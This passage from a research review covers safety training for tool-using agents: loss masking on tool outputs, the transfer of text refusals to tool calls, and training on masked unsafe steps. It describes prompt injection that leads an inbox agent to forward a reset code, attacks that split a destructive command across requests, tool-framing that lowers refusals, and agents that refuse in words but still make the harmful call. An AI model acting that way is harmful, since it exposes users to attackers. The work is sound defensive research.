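| After SFT | Agent's own and terminal output | 4.4% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| After RL | Agent's own | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| After RL | Agent's own and terminal output | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

The scores were similar after SFT, although the 8B model was slightly worse with the extra loss. After RL, the 4B model with the extra loss did better on both measures. The 8B model did worse on a single attempt but solved 24 tasks at least once, compared with 21 under the usual mask.

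The standard errors after RL are about 0.4 to 0.5 points for pass@1 and 1.2 to 1.4 for pass@16. The 4B gain in pass@1 is therefore fairly well supported, while the 8B differences, which go in both directions, are borderline. These errors reflect only random variation between repeated attempts, and a second training run might shift the results further. The largest gain was on a code-editing benchmark not used in training, where the 4B model's pass@1 after RL was 13.9% instead of 9.7%.

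Results at intermediate weights suggest a trade-off at 8B. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts after RL rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.4%, 11.0% and 11.0%.

For safety, pass@1 is often the more relevant measure. Extra attempts are useful when a developer can check the results and keep a good one, but an agent that forwards a reset code can't take it back. These results also give little reason to unmask tool outputs in a safety SFT run with no RL after it.

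### How action-only training affects prediction

Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients. At several points during SFT, they computed the gradients of the loss on the agent's own tokens and of the loss on terminal output, using the same 256 held-out trajectories for both. For the model trained with the usual mask, they measured the terminal-output gradient but did not use it to update the parameters.

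The cosine similarity $c$ between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It determines how much learning to act also helps the model predict. A small step of size $\eta$ along the action gradient changes the loss on terminal output by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}} \approx -\eta\, c\, \lVert g_{\text{obs}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{act}} \rVert$$

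where $g_{\text{act}}$ and $g_{\text{obs}}$ are the two gradients. At the start, $c$ was 0.83, so training on actions also improved the predictions of terminal output. Within 10 to 20 of the 781 steps, $c$ fell to the noise level and this benefit disappeared.

Under the usual mask, the observation gradient also grew to about 41 times the size of the action gradient. The model had largely fitted the demonstrated actions, which made their gradient small, but still had much to learn about terminal output. When the loss covered both actions and observations, the observation gradient stayed about half the size of the action gradient.

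On 300 held-out trajectories, the model trained with the usual mask predicted most of the terminal output worse than the original Qwen3 model did, so training had changed its behaviour at masked positions. The model trained with the extra loss predicted the output better than the original did, including error messages, though its largest gain was on a fixed heading that starts every output.

The gradient analysis doesn't fully explain why the predictions of terminal output got worse. If the two gradients are at right angles, a small training step on actions should leave those predictions unchanged. Small harmful effects may have added up over hundreds of steps.

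After RL, the 8B model with the extra loss had moved less from its starting point and kept more variety in its commands, mostly in arguments and file paths rather than in the first tokens. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more than the default memory. Only the agent with the extra loss solved it, by varying the launch settings until it raised the memory from 128 to 1,024 megabytes. Sampling more randomly from the model without the extra loss did not close the gap in pass@16.

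### Does the content of the outputs matter?

Zhang and colleagues also trained 8B models on altered data. Pass@1 after SFT fell from 7.9% to 3.7% when they paired commands with terminal output from other trajectories, but stayed at 7.9% when they replaced the output with unrelated server logs in the same format.

The mismatched output may have taught the model to ignore feedback. After an error, it repeated the same command 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained on correct pairs. It may also have learned false consequences for commands, and the scores don't separate these two possible causes.

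Training on terminal output alone produced models that solved no tasks, even when it came after a full round of training on actions. The models may have invented terminal output instead of running commands, but a score of zero isn't enough to confirm this.

None of these altered-data models went through RL, so the controls don't show that the gains after RL depend on learning what commands really do.

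Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested that link with a different training method, RL. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write a prediction of the next observation, and rewarded predictions for similarity to the true observation. One control rewarded similarity to a real observation from a different moment, and another set the reward by coin flip. The table gives the results on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, where the prompt listed the allowed actions.

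| Reward in training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Similarity to the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Similarity to a mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Rewarding the wrong observation lowered prediction accuracy by 30 points but single-attempt success by less than three. Even random rewards produced most of the gain. When the prompt didn't list the allowed actions, the model trained on true observations had the lowest single-attempt success of the three, at 9.0% compared with 14.5% and 14.3%.

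All three trained models made fewer invalid moves, got stuck in loops less often, and compared alternative actions more often in their reasoning. These habits apparently came from the training itself and did not require correct information about the environment.

The study casts doubt on the idea that better prediction causes better action, but it doesn't refute the results from terminal agents. Che and colleagues rewarded predictions that the model wrote itself, while Zhang and colleagues applied a loss to recorded output. Mismatched observations also did far more damage in the terminal experiment. Applying RL to the models trained on altered data in that experiment would help settle the question.

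### Predicting tool outputs during RL

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann et al., 2026) adds the prediction loss during RL. It applies the RL loss to the agent's tokens and a separately weighted cross-entropy loss to the terminal output. If every run of a task fails, GRPO has no successful runs to compare with the failed ones, so the agent learns nothing from the RL loss. It can still learn from the terminal output, which shows what its commands did.

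The weight on the prediction loss has to be small. Shrivastava and colleagues tried values between 0.001 and 0.2, and those from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. At 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse into runs whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless for the task. The collapse probably comes from the parameters that acting and predicting share, because the prediction loss is computed only on the output tokens and so doesn't directly reward choosing commands with predictable output.

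With a weight of 0.05, an 8-billion-parameter model's success on held-out tasks similar to its training tasks rose from 54.9% under ordinary RL to 63.7%. Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were less consistent. A 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 5.2% to 10.8%. The 8B model's rose from 2.7% to 5.2%, but each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this could be chance. A third model, already trained on expert demonstrations, barely changed, from 7.6% to 7.9%. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method after action-only SFT, their 8B model reached 9.6%, compared with 12.3% under ordinary RL.

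Cross-entropy pushes hard on text that nobody could predict, such as random IDs in tool outputs. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of this text by changing the loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct token, cross-entropy pushes up that token's raw score with strength $1-p$. The paper uses $1-p$ as the loss instead, which gives a push of $p(1-p)$, so the push is small when $p$ is small.

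| Probability of the correct token | Push under cross-entropy | Push under the loss $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Cross-entropy gives an unpredictable ID the largest gradient, while the new loss gives it almost none. Lu and colleagues also drop tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence. They apply the prediction loss only to outputs that follow actions the model was unsure about, and reduce its weight as the agent's reward rises.

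With GRPO, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on household tasks and from 60.6% to 68.6% on simulated online shopping. A 7-billion-parameter model gained three and four points, respectively. On questions that require a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 43.9% to 44.8%. Training on retrieved text apparently did no harm with a filtered prediction loss, although it did when Jin and colleagues applied the RL loss to that text.

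### What this could mean for safety

There appears to be no direct evidence on how training on tool outputs affects an agent's safety. The agent experiments above measure task success and prediction, but not attack success rate, harmful actions or over-refusal.

Better prediction could help an agent avoid harm. Lu and colleagues point out that standard RL leaves agents prone to irreversible mistakes because it doesn't teach them what their actions do. An agent that expects a forwarding call to expose the reset code has a reason not to make it. If action-only training makes these predictions worse, as it did for terminal output, safety training on demonstrations could weaken the agent's ability to foresee harm. But foreseeing harm is useful only if the agent acts to avoid it, and the same knowledge would help an agent pursuing an attacker's goal.

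Training on tool outputs also dilutes the training signal from the safety decision. In the inbox example, if the prompts stay masked but the emails carry full weight, the number of supervised tokens rises from 400 to 1,000, and the safety decision's share falls from 7.5% to 3.0%. With a weight of 0.05 on the emails, the share is 7.0%, so a small weight avoids most of the dilution.

The planted instruction is a more serious problem, because a loss on the emails trains the model to produce the attacker's text. Cross-entropy gradients are largest on improbable tokens, which probably include an instruction to forward a reset code in an otherwise ordinary email. The model might then reproduce such instructions in its own messages, where another agent could read and follow them. Or it might learn only that emails sometimes contain attacks, which would do no harm and could help it recognise them.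 No experiment seems to have tested either possibility.

Masking the instruction only keeps the agent from learning to write it. To learn to resist the instruction, the agent still needs a loss on its later decision.

A developer can train the model to predict some parts of a tool output and mask others. Shrivastava and colleagues leave their software's warning messages out of the prediction loss because the model memorised them within about 60 steps. A developer who plants attacks in training data knows where they are, and could mask those passages and any private data while keeping a small loss weight on the rest of the output. Testing this would require training three models on the same trajectories, one with the usual mask, one with all tool outputs supervised and one with only the harmless parts supervised, then comparing attack success, over-refusal and the number of invented tool results.

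## Does training refusals in text stop harmful tool calls?

Safety training for language models mostly teaches them to refuse in writing, but an agent can also do harm through a tool call. The inbox agent may learn to write "I can't forward that code" and still call the tool that forwards it. Recent experiments show that refusal training in text only sometimes reduces harmful calls, and that training on harmless agent tasks can increase them.

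### Why a refusal and a tool call are separate decisions

One turn can contain both text and a tool call, and a simple agent loop runs any well-formed call regardless of the text around it. Suppose a turn has at most one call. If $q$ is the probability that the model opens the turn with a call, and $r$ is the probability that it adds a call after opening with text, then

$$P(\text{call}) = q + (1-q)\,r$$

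With $q = 0.30$ and $r = 0.20$, the agent makes the call 44% of the time. If refusal training cuts $q$ to 0.05 but leaves $r$ unchanged, the agent opens with text 95% of the time instead of 70%, but it still makes the call 24% of the time. A turn that opens with a call can also end in a written refusal, which comes too late to prevent the call.

A written refusal in the training data normally ends with an end-of-turn token. If the loss includes that token, training also lowers $r$, at least in contexts like the training examples. But refusal data from ordinary chat contains no tool definitions, so the effect on prompts with tools depends on how similarly the model processes prompts with and without them. Ren and Sutherland's formula represents this similarity as $K$.

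### Refusing in words and calling anyway

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how often models refuse a harmful request in writing but call the tool anyway. Seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters were given a tool that fetches web pages. Each prompt asked the model to use a particular page for one of 296 harmful tasks. The models called the tool on 8% to 90% of these requests, and in 33.6% of the turns with a call, the model also refused in writing. That share was zero for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls, and 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had earlier found the same mismatch in frontier models.

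The tool in this test only reads a page, so a model that fetches the page and then refuses may do no harm. If a tool call forwards a reset code, however, the call itself does the harm. A model can also give a harmful reply without calling a tool. Mistral-7B rarely used the tool in this test, but 64.5% of its 273 replies without a call were harmful.

### How tools change the response to a harmful request

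*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched requests with and without tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. The researchers scored tool calls with 20 fixed rules, which flag actions such as requesting protected patient data or placing a trade without an approval ticket. For each of five models, they counted how many of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. The last two columns of the table come from an experiment on the models' internal states, described below.

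| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls reversed by restoring the refusal signal | Reversed by making a safe call instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% | 3% |

A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicts its rate of unsafe tool calls. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refuse about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals fail to carry over to tool calls more than twice as often. Command R looks safest partly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

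The prompts with tools also named the tools explicitly, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) controlled for this better in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* by keeping each harmful request the same and changing only the instructions and tools around it. An agent-style system prompt had little effect by itself. Refusals fell in all eight models when the tools were visible, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in prose. They fell further when the instructions asked for a tool call. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 40% and then 10%, while Gemma-4-12B's fell from 94% to 85% and then 78%.

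Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to score the chat replies but scored the runs with tools by the calls they contained, which could explain part of the difference. But the direction of the effect is well supported. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* also reports fewer refusals for requests framed as tool operations, including in the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Can restoring the refusal signal stop the calls?

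Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that models with tools no longer recognise harmful requests. A simple measure of harmfulness, built from the models' internal states in chat, still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well when tools were present. But at the same measured level of harmfulness, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. They could not tell which stage of training causes this, so it remains unproven that text-only refusal training is responsible.

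Gupta and colleagues tested whether a weakened refusal signal explains the unsafe calls. They took the average internal state just before the reply to harmful chat requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scaled the result to a direction $\hat r$ of length 1. The signal is the component of the model's state $h$ along that direction, $h \cdot \hat r$. In four of the five models it was weaker with tools than in chat, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. They then restored the signal to its level in the matching chat prompt:

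$$h' = h_{\text{tool}} + \left(h_{\text{chat}} \cdot \hat r - h_{\text{tool}} \cdot \hat r\right)\hat r$$

This reversed 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of the reversals, the model made no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether the model acts more than how safely it acts.

The low reversal rates don't prove that refusal and tool use are mostly independent, because $\hat r$ may be a poor measure of refusal. Removing $\hat r$ made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often, when removing a refusal signal should make them refuse less. In Llama, the signal was not measurably weaker with tools, so there was little to restore.

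Strengthening the signal beyond its level in chat reduced unsafe calls further, but in Mistral and Llama, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests. A milder setting in Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts without reducing harmless tool use.

### A small test of refusal training

Nawal and colleagues tested refusal training directly by fine-tuning each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. None of the examples included a tool definition, call or output. The test used 296 different harmful requests, along with harmless requests to summarize the same web pages.

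| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before and after | Calls on harmless requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100% → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
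| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% |

In the top three rows, training on text made the models less likely to call the tool for a harmful purpose, but they still used it for summaries. The loss did not include any tool-call tokens, so the effect of the text training spread to tool calls through shared parameters. Kong and colleagues saw this kind of spread as a fault, but it is useful here.

The other results are less encouraging. Llama-3.2-3B stopped making about a fifth of its harmless calls. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool altogether, and Qwen began to produce repeated tool-call tokens. All 160 training examples showed the model answering in text, which may have taught some models to answer in text whatever the request. Training on only the 80 harmless examples would help separate this effect from that of the refusals.

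Every model was trained with the same recipe and a single random seed, so a different learning rate or seed might change which runs succeeded. The 80 refusals drew on only eight short texts, and more varied refusals might transfer differently.

A separate experiment hints at which models benefit from fine-tuning. Nawal and colleagues strengthened a text-refusal signal inside the models without training them, and compared the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Harmful calls fell by 6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 33 in Hermes-3 and 71 in Mistral-Nemo, but rose by 12 in Qwen. The three models that improved rank in the same order by their gains from fine-tuning, though with so few models this could be a coincidence.

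### Training on harmless agent tasks

The transfer also works in reverse. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on demonstrations of ordinary web browsing or coding tasks, with no harmful examples, and success on harmful tasks rose in every case.

| Model and training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
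|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
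| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Part of this increase comes from greater competence, because an agent has to be able to operate a website before it can misuse it. Qwen's web agent completed far more harmful tasks after training, even though it refused more of them. These tasks need at most four steps, so learning the correct format for web actions may have been enough to complete them.

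The clearest sign of lost safety comes from Llama's coding agent. After training, it was no better at harmless tasks, but its completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 23 percentage points and its refusal rate on them fell by 13. The web agents' refusal rates should be interpreted with some caution, because their prompt included the instruction to "try your best not to reject user's demand".

Hahm and colleagues traced the change to the start of the response. All of the original Llama model's refusals on harmful web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of those on harmful coding tasks began with "I can't". After web training, the model instead gave high probability to opening tokens that start an action. This is expected from the loss on the demonstrations, because every demonstration starts the task immediately. Training on them makes such openings more likely, and the change spreads to harmful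 requests that never appeared in training.

The fine-tuned agents still seemed to represent the harm internally. A classifier applied to their internal states gave high scores to phrases such as "hacking tools" but a low score at the point where the agent began its reply. *DataShield* (2026) reports a similar pattern in chat models, where harmless fine-tuning made the models more compliant but left their perception of harm intact.

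The effect also appears in a larger model. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios where an agent could leak information to pursue a goal. The model leaked in 4.6% of runs before fine-tuning on harmless tool-use trajectories and in 15.5% afterwards.

### Adding a refusal to the start of the response

If an agent fails to refuse because of how its response begins, a developer can supply the opening tokens. Hahm and colleagues forced every response from the fine-tuned Llama agents to begin with "I can't". The web agent then completed none of the harmful tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The coding agent still completed 48.1% of harmful tasks, compared with 63.4% without the prefix.

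Starting with a refusal therefore makes harmful action less likely but does not rule it out. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found the same weakness in a coding model after harmful fine-tuning. The model strongly favoured starting with a refusal on 68 requests, but harmful content followed on 52 of them.

Hahm and colleagues then searched for prefixes that work better than "I can't". Their method, PING, uses a language model to propose prefixes, then scores each one on a small set of tasks by how often the agent completes the harmless tasks and refuses the harmful ones. The best prefixes raised the refusal rate by an average of 68 points for web agents and 45 for coding agents, and lowered success on harmless tasks by about 2 points.

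The position of the added text mattered. The Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when its response began with an optimised prefix, but only 14.3% when text optimised in the same way was added to the end of the user's prompt. PING changes no weights, so it works around the effect of the fine-tuning without undoing it.

### Supervising the action itself

A developer can also apply the loss to the action that keeps the agent safe. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ReDiR, which targets attacks that spread a harmful task over several innocent-looking requests. For example, an attacker might ask for one function that returns the first half of a destructive command and another that returns the second half, then ask the agent to run the two together.

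ReDiR leaves the agent's own model frozen and trains only a small add-on. Before each action, the add-on reads the trajectory and produces eight vectors, which the software appends to the model's input. The loss trains the add-on to produce vectors that steer the model towards a safe action.

Dai and colleagues create the targets by showing the same model the whole harmful task in one plain request and sampling its responses. They keep only responses that refuse for a valid reason and end the task with a correctly formatted stop call, so each refusal is an action the software can carry out. The supervised tokens depend on what the model does without help when it sees the original, spread-out version of the task.

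| Response without help | Tokens of the target that carry loss |
|---|---|
| Stops safely with a valid stop call | None |
| Judges the risk correctly but makes no valid stop call | The stop call |
| Anything else | The whole target, reasoning included |

The middle row covers cases where an agent's actions don't match its words. If the inbox agent already writes in its reasoning that it shouldn't forward the code but never makes the stop call, training supervises only the call, not the reasoning.

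With $S_i$ as the set of supervised tokens in example $i$, and $N$ as the number of examples with at least one such token, the safety loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_{j\in S_i} w_{ij}\log p(\tilde y_{ij}\mid c_i,\tilde y_{i,<j})}{\sum_{j\in S_i} w_{ij}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the trajectory so far, $\tilde y_i$ is the target, and $p$ is the frozen model's probability with the eight vectors in its input. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 4 for the first 16 tokens of reasoning and for the tokens that open the stop call and name its function. All other supervised tokens have weight 1.

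For example, in a target with 150 tokens of reasoning and a 30-token stop call, the weights raise the first 16 tokens from 9% to 26% of the total weight, and the five tokens that open the call and name the function from 3% to 8%. The loss averages within each example first, so an example that supervises only a short stop call counts as much as one that supervises a full target.

A second loss term protects ordinary behaviour. Dai and colleagues save a useful response to each of $M$ harmless trajectories, then penalise changes in the model's predictions along those responses:

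$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t=1}^{n_k} \mathrm{KL}\left(P_{k,t}\,\|\,Q_{k,t}\right)$$

The penalty applies at $n_k$ output positions in response $k$. At the $t$-th position, $P_{k,t}$ is the frozen model's next-token distribution with the eight vectors in its input, and $Q_{k,t}$ is its distribution without them. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + 3\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$. The KL penalty covers only harmless behaviour, so it doesn't pull the agent back towards its old responses to attacks.

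### How well the action-based method works

Dai and colleagues trained the add-on on file-system tasks and tested it on 295 attacks in eight other settings, such as databases and online shops. They also ran AgentDojo, a separate prompt-injection benchmark.

| Model | Success of spread-out attacks | Success of prompt injection | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% → 6.1% | 20.7% → 13.1% | 83.5% → 88.7% |
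| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% → 0.0% | 17.1% → 11.8% | 56.7% → 54.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% → 6.8% | 4.1% → 3.5% | 27.8% → 26.7% |

The drop in spread-out attacks is large, and it carries over to tools absent from training. In a separate test, the agent refused none of 50 harmless tasks, although a sample that small can't rule out an over-refusal rate of a few percent. The method helped much less against prompt injection, the kind of attack the inbox agent faces. That may be because the training attacks came from the user, not from tool output.

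The choice of weights affected the success rate in a test of 30 attacks on Qwen3.5-9B. With the settings above, no attacks succeeded. Removing the extra weight from the opening reasoning tokens raised the success rate to 33.3%, and removing the extra weight from the tokens that start the stop call raised the rate to 20.0%. Doubling the weight on the stop-call tokens from 4 to 8 also raised the rate, to 10.0%.

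Dai and colleagues used these comparisons to choose the final settings, and some of the tasks came from two of the eight settings in the main test, so the results above may be slightly optimistic. In another test of 30 attacks from the same three domains, 6.7% succeeded under the chosen settings.

There is much less evidence for the rule that selects the supervised tokens. Of 69 candidate trajectory-target pairs that required correction, 22 needed loss on the stop call alone. But the final training set kept one target per trajectory, which left 34 examples with loss on the whole target and only two with loss on the stop call alone, so the add-on learned almost entirely from full targets. The KL term used another 20 examples, all harmless. Dai and colleagues did not test the method without the selection rule or without the KL term.

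They also did not train a version on written refusals alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from supervising the stop call. Nawal and colleagues recommend comparing training on refusals, on call decisions and on both, with the same training budget for each.

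## What does a model learn from unsafe steps that it sees but is not trained on?

The trajectories in Dai and colleagues' training set go partway towards harm before the safe response begins. Those earlier steps are in the model's context, but the loss covers only the response. Developers of coding, search and household agents often treat ordinary mistakes the same way, keeping the mistaken step in the context but training only on the correction. In safety training, the hope is that the model learns to recover from an unsafe step without learning to take it.

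### Making a mistake and correcting it

Let $h$ be the history so far, $e$ a mistaken step and $c$ the correction that follows it. The probability that the model writes both is

$$p(e, c \mid h) = p(e \mid h)\; p(c \mid h, e)$$

Ordinary SFT on such a trajectory minimises $-\log p(e \mid h) - \log p(c \mid h, e)$, which makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Masking the mistake removes the first term. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses the second term to train reasoning models, treating the problem and the wrong steps as fixed context and computing the loss only on a new continuation.

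Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 30% of runs and corrects it in 20% of those runs.

| Training | Makes the mistake | Corrects it once made | Leaves it uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| Loss on the mistake and the correction | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Loss on the correction only | 30% | 90% | 3% |

The last row assumes that training doesn't change how often the agent makes the mistake. Training could raise or lower that rate through shared parameters, but no term in the loss is designed to change it.

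In the inbox example, the value of this training depends on where the mistake occurs. Suppose that in the first 60 of its 150 tokens of reasoning about the emails, the agent concludes that it should forward the reset code, and in the next 90 it notes that the instruction came from an email, not from the user. Masking the first 60 tokens leaves 340 supervised tokens and raises the decision's share of them from 7.5% to 8.8%. The agent hasn't acted yet, so a correction still prevents the harm.

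If the mistake is the forwarding call itself, the agent has already sent the code before the model reads the result. The harm then depends on how often the agent makes the mistake, which is still 30% after masked training. *TAP* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out everyday tasks, describes a similar case, in which an agent asked to free up disk space deletes files the user still needs. Dai and colleagues discard training trajectories in which earlier actions have already caused the harm, because controlling the next action can no longer prevent it.

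A late correction can still limit the damage, for instance by warning the user to cancel the code. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate skill and tests it in 50 scenarios. A reward model trained on people's preferences about how to recover improved the results, even for agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such training is useful, but it addresses what happens after the call.

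### A safety test with and without the mask

The most direct safety evidence comes from reasoning models without tools. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a failure they call self-jailbreak, where a model notes early in its reasoning that a request is harmful and then overrides that judgement. In one example, the model recognises that a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, then supposes that the user could be a student. More often, the model decides that adding a warning is enough. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed.

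One version of Chain-of-Guardrail, the training method from Mao and colleagues, keeps the flawed reasoning in the training example. The original model adds a self-check that revisits the flawed part, then writes a safe answer. The loss covers only the self-check and the answer. Mao and colleagues compared this with a loss on the whole sequence, including the flawed reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, where lower scores mean less harmful output. In the last column, the model was trained on examples with the flawed reasoning rewritten, and the loss covered the whole sequence.

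| Benchmark | Before training | Loss on everything | Flawed reasoning masked | Flawed reasoning rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 45.45 | 23.64 | 16.14 | 13.18 |
| StrongREJECT | 13.62 | 5.37 | 1.45 | 1.89 |
| WildJailbreak | 38.80 | 22.40 | 8.00 | 9.20 |
| PAIR attacks | 81.71 | 59.76 | 26.83 | 28.05 |

Training on every step, including the unsafe ones, still made the model safer, but masking the unsafe steps improved safety much more. The gap was widest on PAIR, where an attacking model keeps rewording its request. There, the model trained without the mask improved only 40% as much as the one trained with it.

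Some of the gap may come from dilution, because supervising a long stretch of flawed reasoning can also reduce the weight on the self-check. The scores also combine the two probabilities. They count harmful answers, so they don't show whether a model has stopped overriding its own judgement or still does so and then catches the error.

Rewriting the flawed reasoning worked about as well as masking it, and better on the larger Qwen3-32B, where the average score was 6.1 with rewriting and 9.9 with masking. So most of the benefit seems to come from not training the model to imitate the flaw, and keeping the flaw in the context may add little on these tests. An advantage of rewriting over masking is that it trains the model on a sound analysis at the point where the mistake would occur, and so acts directly on $p(e \mid h)$.

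Masked training only slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on maths, science and coding, from 81.3% to 80.8%. But the comparison with and without the mask covers only safety scores, so the mask's own effect on capability and over-refusal is unknown. The comparison also doesn't show whether a self-check in reasoning would stop a harmful tool call.

### Masked mistakes in agent training

For agents that use tools, the evidence concerns capability. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 18,000 trajectories in which a stronger model worked on software bugs. When a step caused the terminal to return an error message, they masked that step from the loss but left it in the context.

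On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the mask raised the share solved from 40.2% to 42.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for the 32-billion-parameter one. These runs also ordered the tasks from easy to hard. Without that ordering, the mask added 2.4 points for the smaller model and 3.0 for the larger. Each gain is 10 to 15 issues, so any one of them could be chance, but scores were higher with the mask in all four comparisons.

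In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a 110-billion-parameter teacher model to check the actions of a small Llama 2 agent. When the teacher flagged an action as wrong, it generated a reflection and a corrected action. The agent's mistakes stayed in the trajectories. Chen and colleagues then retrained the base model on 708 of these trajectories and half of their expert demonstrations. The table gives average rewards, where 1 is complete success.

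| Training | Shopping | Household, familiar | Household, new | Science, familiar | Science, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.541 |
| Corrected trajectories added, no mask | 0.595 | 0.816 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.576 |
| Corrected trajectories added, mistakes masked | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.664 | 0.660 |

The corrected trajectories mattered more than the mask. Adding them raised the average score from 0.624 to 0.665, and also masking the mistakes raised it to 0.672. On familiar household tasks, the agent did clearly better without the mask. Chen and colleagues suggest that these tasks tolerate wrong moves, so an agent that has learned some of them explores more. If that is right, the result has little bearing on a forwarding call, where a wrong move can't be tolerated.

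Other methods differ in where the mistakes come from. *ReTerm* (2026) gives a terminal agent its own failed attempt as context and trains it on a teacher's recovery, keeping only recoveries that pass the task's tests. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) plants wrong turns in its demonstrations, then trains on the moves that back out of them and the correct moves elsewhere. Planted mistakes come with reliable labels, but they may differ from the mistakes the agent would make.

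### Does it help to read the unsafe text?

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* offers a reason to keep a mistake in the context even if rewriting it works as well as masking it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of OLMo, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier scored every sentence, and the masked version of SLUNG, their method, removed the loss from sentences that scored as possibly or definitely toxic.

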